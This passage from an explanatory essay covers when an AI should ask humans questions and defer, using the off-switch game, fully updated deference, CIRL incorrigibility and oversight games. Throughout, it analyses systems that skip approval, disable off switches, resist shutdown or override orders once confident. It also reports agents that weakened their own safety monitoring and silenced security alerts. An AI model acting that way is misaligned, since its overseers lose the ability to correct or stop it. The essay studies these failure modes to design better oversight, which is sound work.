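The researchers tested this on an experiment that divides people between two versions of something and counts the successes in each group. The counts varied more than the model assumed. The typical error in the estimated success rates was 0.106 with the standard method and 0.071 with an $\alpha$ of 0.115. When they divided people at random, the same change in the update lowered the error from 0.109 to 0.090. So a large part of the benefit in this test came from learning less from the data, and the rest from choosing a better design.

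In a second test, the model had the right straight line but assigned too little probability to extreme measurement errors. The robust method had an error of 0.247, barely better than the standard method's 0.257. Standard updating with randomly chosen measurements had an error of 0.682. Choosing questions with a wrong model can therefore still be much better than choosing at random if the model is right about the main relationship.

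The test with two versions also favoured the robust method, because the true success rates came from the assumed prior, and discounting the data does less harm when the prior is correct. In one variant with 100 people, strongly robust settings assigned everyone to the same version and so collected no data on the other. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that their designs may be too conservative.

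The adversary doesn't help with the colleague's folders. Abdulsamad and colleagues measure the distance between models with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the adversary gives any probability to something that the original model rules out. A finite budget therefore protects against wrong probabilities only among the possibilities that the original model allows.

### Choosing for the worst case

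A designer who doesn't trust any prior can do without one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that is consistent with a person's feedback. If $\mathcal{R}$ is that set and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$, their method chooses the $x$ that achieves

$$\min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

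In one example, a simulated person likes some of the objects along a road more than others, and the system has to estimate how much she prefers one route to another. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the system can only narrow it to between -0.62 and 1.02. The method reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. A system that picked any reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

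The worst-case loss also shows when a system needs more feedback. Here, the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which route Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli use the measure to choose what to deploy, but a system could also use it to choose questions. For instance, if every possible answer to a question would halve the range, asking it would reduce the worst-case error from 0.82 to 0.41.

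This caution is wasteful when a good prior is available. Without asking, the worst possible loss in the folder example is 40 for deleting and 10 for leaving the folder alone, so the method never deletes. If users want 99% of the deletions, it loses an average of 9.5 per folder compared with deleting. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the set, and one mistaken answer can remove it if the system treats feedback as certain.

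### When earlier teaching missed something

*Asking Smarter Questions* tests reward learning when the robot has a wrong model of its teacher. A simulated person gives a robot arm ten demonstrations of how to carry a utensil or a cup of coffee, but ignores one or two features they care about, such as the arm's distance from people. The standard method assumes that the teacher considered every feature, so it starts with a misleading prior for the ignored ones and uses its first questions to correct that prior.

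The researchers use an existing method to detect which features the demonstrations taught poorly, and then revise the robot's prior. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, returns to a flat prior for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects hardly matter. It is then most uncertain about the poorly taught features, so it asks about those when it chooses questions by information gain.

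The revised prior led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 simulated setups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setup. In a study with 12 people, the revised prior also improved what the robot learned, as did giving people a note about which feature to focus on. The robot in that study received a correct list of the poorly taught features, so the study didn't test the effect of mistakes in detecting them.

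In the simulations, when the detection method wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded good information and started from a worse position. Focusing people's attention also caused problems when the teacher had neglected only one feature. Performance improved for the first few questions and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

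The method also needs every relevant feature to be on the robot's list from the start. It can recover a feature that a teacher neglected, but not one that the designers left out. Some earlier methods address such omissions by flagging behaviour that no reward function in the robot's model explains well.

### Guards that a designer can add

A designer can start by building in doubt about the prior. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that users want 99% of deletions and a 5% chance that they want only 85%. It can audit 20 past deletions by asking users whether they wanted each one. Assuming they always answer correctly, the audit would find at least two unwanted deletions 82% of the time if the true rate is 85%, and 2% of the time if it is 99%.

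If it finds two, it starts asking the 90% reviewer about every folder, at 0.5 per question. The audit is then worth about 0.15 for each later folder. It costs 2.0 per audited deletion, or 40 in total, so its benefit exceeds its cost after about 270 folders. An assistant that was certain of the 99% figure would value the audit at zero.

The designer can also add a possibility such as "there is some other reason to keep this folder", perhaps with a probability of 2% and a loss of 40. An open question about reasons to keep the folder is then worth up to 0.8. The 2% is a guess, but leaving the possibility out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

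Sensitivity analysis shows which errors would change the decision. If $p$ is the true probability that the user wants the deletion, asking the 90% reviewer and following the answer gains $36 - 37p$ compared with deleting the folder straight away. At 0.5 per question, asking is better whenever $p$ is below about 0.96. The designer doesn't need to know whether $p$ is 0.85 or 0.92, only whether it is above 0.96. But this analysis varies only the quantities in the model, so it can't reveal something the model omits, such as the colleague.

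Random queries can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in the model. An assistant that audits a random 2% of its deletions will check 20 of every 1,000, even if it values each question at zero. A random sample also meets Tang and colleagues' requirement that the data represent the cases the system will face. If a colleague relied on 10% of the deleted folders, and the audits include an open question about whether the deletion caused any problems, 20 audits would have a 12% chance of missing all the folders the colleague relied on.

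Random audits are much worse at finding rare disasters. The assistant would need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching an error that happens once in 1,000 deletions. It can audit the riskiest deletions ten times as often as the others, and give each of those audits a tenth of the weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

The designer should also compare predicted gains with actual ones. The overconfident assistant expects 9.5 per folder and earns 2.5, so the designer could detect a problem from even a short record of results. Smaller errors take longer to find. The two reviewers who always agree are predicted to add 0.55 per folder but actually subtract 0.26. Because the effect on a single folder can range from -10 to +40, the designer would need roughly 230 folders with known outcomes to tell the two averages apart with reasonable confidence.

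It's often quicker to check an earlier step of the calculation. Two independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time should disagree on about 18% of folders. They would have about a 2% chance of agreeing on 20 folders in a row, so such a run strongly suggests that they aren't independent. This check doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

Comparing predicted and actual gains requires outcomes, and the system may never observe some of them. If it leaves a folder alone, the user may never mention that they wanted it deleted. A system that never asks questions also has no answers to compare with its predictions, which is another reason to reserve some questions for random audits. Even with a good model, some shortfall from the predicted gains is normal because simulated estimates are biased upward.

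None of these guards works if the people answering have the same blind spot as the model. A reviewer who doesn't know that a colleague uses the folder will approve the deletion, and the audit will count it as correct.

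## Would a system that asks by this rule accept correction?

A system that values questions by their effect on its decisions treats an order to stop as more evidence about what people want. It obeys if that evidence makes stopping look like the best action, which it usually does while the system is unsure what people want and trusts their judgement. As the system becomes more confident about what people want, it has less incentive to obey, even if it is wrong.

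### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this incentive in a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person is $u$, but it doesn't know $u$. It has three options:

1. Act without consulting the person, disabling its off switch if necessary. This is worth $u$.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
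3. Announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $u$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the person knows $u$ and always judges correctly. They allow the action when $u$ is positive and stop it when $u$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)]$ on average. A robot that decides alone gets the better of acting and switching off on its present knowledge, $\max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

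$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0)$$

This incentive is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for a choice between acting and doing nothing, so it is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm. In the folder example, where $u$ is either 10 or -40 and the prior is 0.85, the incentive is the EVPI of 6.0 calculated earlier.

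The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about $u$. A lightning strike carries no such information, so a robot that expects its action to do good would prefer to disable a switch that lightning might trip.

The first option covers both skipping a request for approval and disabling the switch, which are very different in practice. If the system doesn't ask only because asking is too burdensome, it still has no reason to resist an objection that someone volunteers. But if no answer could change its decision, it has no reason to ask or to obey.

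### Human error and growing certainty

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring for any belief and any error rates. In the folder example, if the user wants the deletion with probability $p$ and the reviewer is right with probability $r$, deferring is worth

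$$10pr - 40(1-p)(1-r)$$

When $p$ is 0.85 and $r$ is 0.9, this beats deleting the folder immediately by 4.55, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) found earlier. The table shows the incentive to defer for other values.

| Probability that the user wants the deletion | Reviewer always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.0 | 4.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.85 | -1.45 |
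| 0.99 | 0.4 | -0.63 | -2.69 |

Unlike EVSI, the incentive to defer can be negative, because deferring means accepting the answer whatever it is. At a probability of 0.99, the assistant prefers to defer only if the reviewer is right more than 96% of the time. A robot that is certain of $u$ will defer only to a person who never makes a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about $u$ are normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(u)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $u$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, then

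$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the person's decisions respond to the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. In some cases the second term should outweigh the first. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

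Even a low error rate in communication can make it better for a robot to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a robot might book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. If the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from -40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and deferring to Alice is worth 18. If the range is -10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5. Neth points out that the robot might mishear Alice's answer. With the first range, it should still defer unless it would confuse "yes" and "no" more than about 31% of the time. With the second, an error rate of just over 1.2% makes it better to book without asking.

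Neth adds that a real system can only approximate Bayes' rule, and that a system which takes this into account may sometimes have reason not to hear from Alice at all, even for free.

### When the system knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to run code that deletes files. Only the person knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

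| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person who can't see the code should say "yes" only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the result is worth 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the person when it has the older code, even though the person is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

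If the assistant could tell the person which version the code suits, always asking would be worth 2 and would again be the best policy. A request for approval should therefore include what the system knows about the case. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial measures, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information, can make the best assistant defer less often.

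### When the system has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this kind of deference lasts only while the system expects to learn something from people. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose the assistant in the folder example can read the user's old messages, which are right about the user's wishes 95% of the time. The probability that the user wants deletion rises from 0.85 to 0.991 if the messages favour it and falls to 0.23 if they don't. In either case, an independent answer from the reviewer who is right 90% of the time can no longer change the decision, so the answer's value drops from 4.55 to zero.

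This is harmless if the assistant has learned what people want, so the objection is about systems that have learned something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch, and the AI concludes that the blue theory is wrong. It sees a benefit in letting people take over, since it believes they know which of the other theories is right. But it expects to do better by avoiding shutdown, finding out which theory is right and acting on it. People want none of the three, so more learning only makes the AI surer of a wrong answer.

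Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replies that a system that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually would still let people switch it off. Russell also argues that finding a rule for learning human values is much easier than writing the values down. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule is probably far simpler than the values, but answers that a system with the wrong rule will pursue whatever that rule teaches it.

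The two positions are partly about different systems. Russell's argument is strong when the system's prior gives the truth some probability and the system interprets people correctly. If the model leaves the truth out, broadening the prior helps only if the broader prior happens to include what the designers overlooked.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a system with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by acting on their preferences than by following their orders literally. But a system with a bad model overrides orders for the same reason, and its own calculations won't reveal that the model is bad.

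### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a system's incentive to accept correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility while learning what that utility is.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, and the person knows which value the gamble has. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the code makes the robot count the -50 as +54. A faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the person orders, because it calculates that the gamble is worth at least 2. The robot is faulty and the gamble is harmful in 5% of cases, which contributes -2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected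 value is negative however well the person gives orders.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from continuing. The same error in the folder example would turn the loss of 40 into a gain of 40. The assistant would then calculate an EVPI of zero, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't change its decision.

Carey next considers a robot with a fixed rule to shut down when ordered, whatever it calculates. The person can now get 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. However, if the switch doesn't work on some route, the faulty robot takes that route.

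Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down instead of doing its job. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose works if the detour around the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if the detour leaves it slightly better off. Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't build one.

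### Broad uncertainty or mandatory approval

One reply to these problems is to keep the system unsure of its goals, so that corrections continue to matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. Extra uncertainty also doesn't help with Carey's sign error unless the system is also unsure about the sign.

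Another reply is to make some approvals mandatory, whatever value the system calculates for them. Designers list the actions that need approval, and the system has to ask and then obey the answer. Suppose the assistant believes users want 99% of deletions. If it is right, obeying a reviewer who is right 90% of the time loses 0.63 per folder. If users want only 85%, obeying gains 4.55. After subtracting 0.5 for each question, mandatory approval is worthwhile if the designers see more than about a 22% chance that 85% is the true figure. That is a lot of doubt to have about routine deletions, but the required chance falls quickly as the possible harm grows.

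*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds this priority into the system's goals. It proves that no single reward can meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every situation where the system could tamper with its own reward or shut down. It therefore uses several rewards in a strict order. The system first uses the safety rewards to rule out actions, then uses the task reward to choose among the rest, so its deference doesn't depend on how much it expects to learn. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead converts a system's goal into one that leads it to accept updates, without relying on its uncertainty about the goal.

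Commercial guidance already includes a simple form of mandatory approval. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* guide tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions because automated monitoring can miss problems.

A fixed list also covers cases where the system doesn't recognise that it should ask. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of them turned off alerts to the security team because an earlier instruction had told it not to send messages during a search. These incidents don't test the value-of-information rule, since nothing in the account suggests that either agent calculated what a question would be worth.

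### Who does the calculation

In all these examples, the supervised system decides which questions to ask, so an error in its prior or utility also affects how much supervision it gets. The overseer can instead decide which cases to inspect, using a separate model and utility. If past audits suggest that users want 85% of deletions, the overseer values a review at 4.55, even if the assistant puts the figure at 99% and values the review at zero.

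*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from learning what people want. It studies when to use a limited amount of human oversight. OpenAI has a monitor of this general kind, which reviews everything an agent has done in a session and can pause the agent and alert the user. A monitor can fail too, but it doesn't rely on the agent to recognize that its own judgment might be wrong.

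The disadvantage is that the overseer often knows less about each case. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf will collapse, with an average loss to the operator of 840. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and a 70% chance of a safe grab worth 430. She therefore expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. The robot foresees the approval, and since asking reduces the payoff by 100, it doesn't ask. The shelf collapses even though both calculated correctly from what they knew.

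The failure disappears if the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and the operator knows this. The request is then a warning, and she stops the robot. If the robot asked about everything, she would learn nothing from a request. To combine the two arrangements, the overseer could choose some cases to inspect and the system could add others, stating its reason for each.

### Rare and irreversible harms

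The choice of model and utility matters most when a harm is both rare and permanent. Suppose a software agent wants to run a command that saves its user 10 but has a small chance of erasing records for good. The loss would be 10,000 to the user, or 1,000,000 if the agent also counts the user's customers. This is the value of asking a reviewer who is always right:

| Losses counted | Chance of 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
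|---|---|---|---|
| The user's only | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Everyone's | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If asking a question adds a loss of 0.5, an agent that counts only the user's losses shouldn't ask when the chance is 1 in 100,000, while one that counts everyone's losses should ask even at 1 in 1,000,000. Both calculations are correct. The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) sums over everyone the decision affects, but an assistant that serves one user may not calculate it that way.

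Checking such a small probability with random audits is impractical. Acting first and accepting correction later doesn't work either, because correction can't restore the records. OpenAI similarly warns developers that its monitoring may detect a problem only after an action is complete and can't undo the action.

Mandatory approval still requires a guess about the probability of harm, but the guess can be much rougher. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. Each approval request then loses 0.5 for the question and about 1.0 in forgone savings. Counting everyone's losses, requiring approval is better than always running the command if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 600,000. The designers can make that judgement once, before the agent runs anything, and let the people who would bear the loss challenge it.
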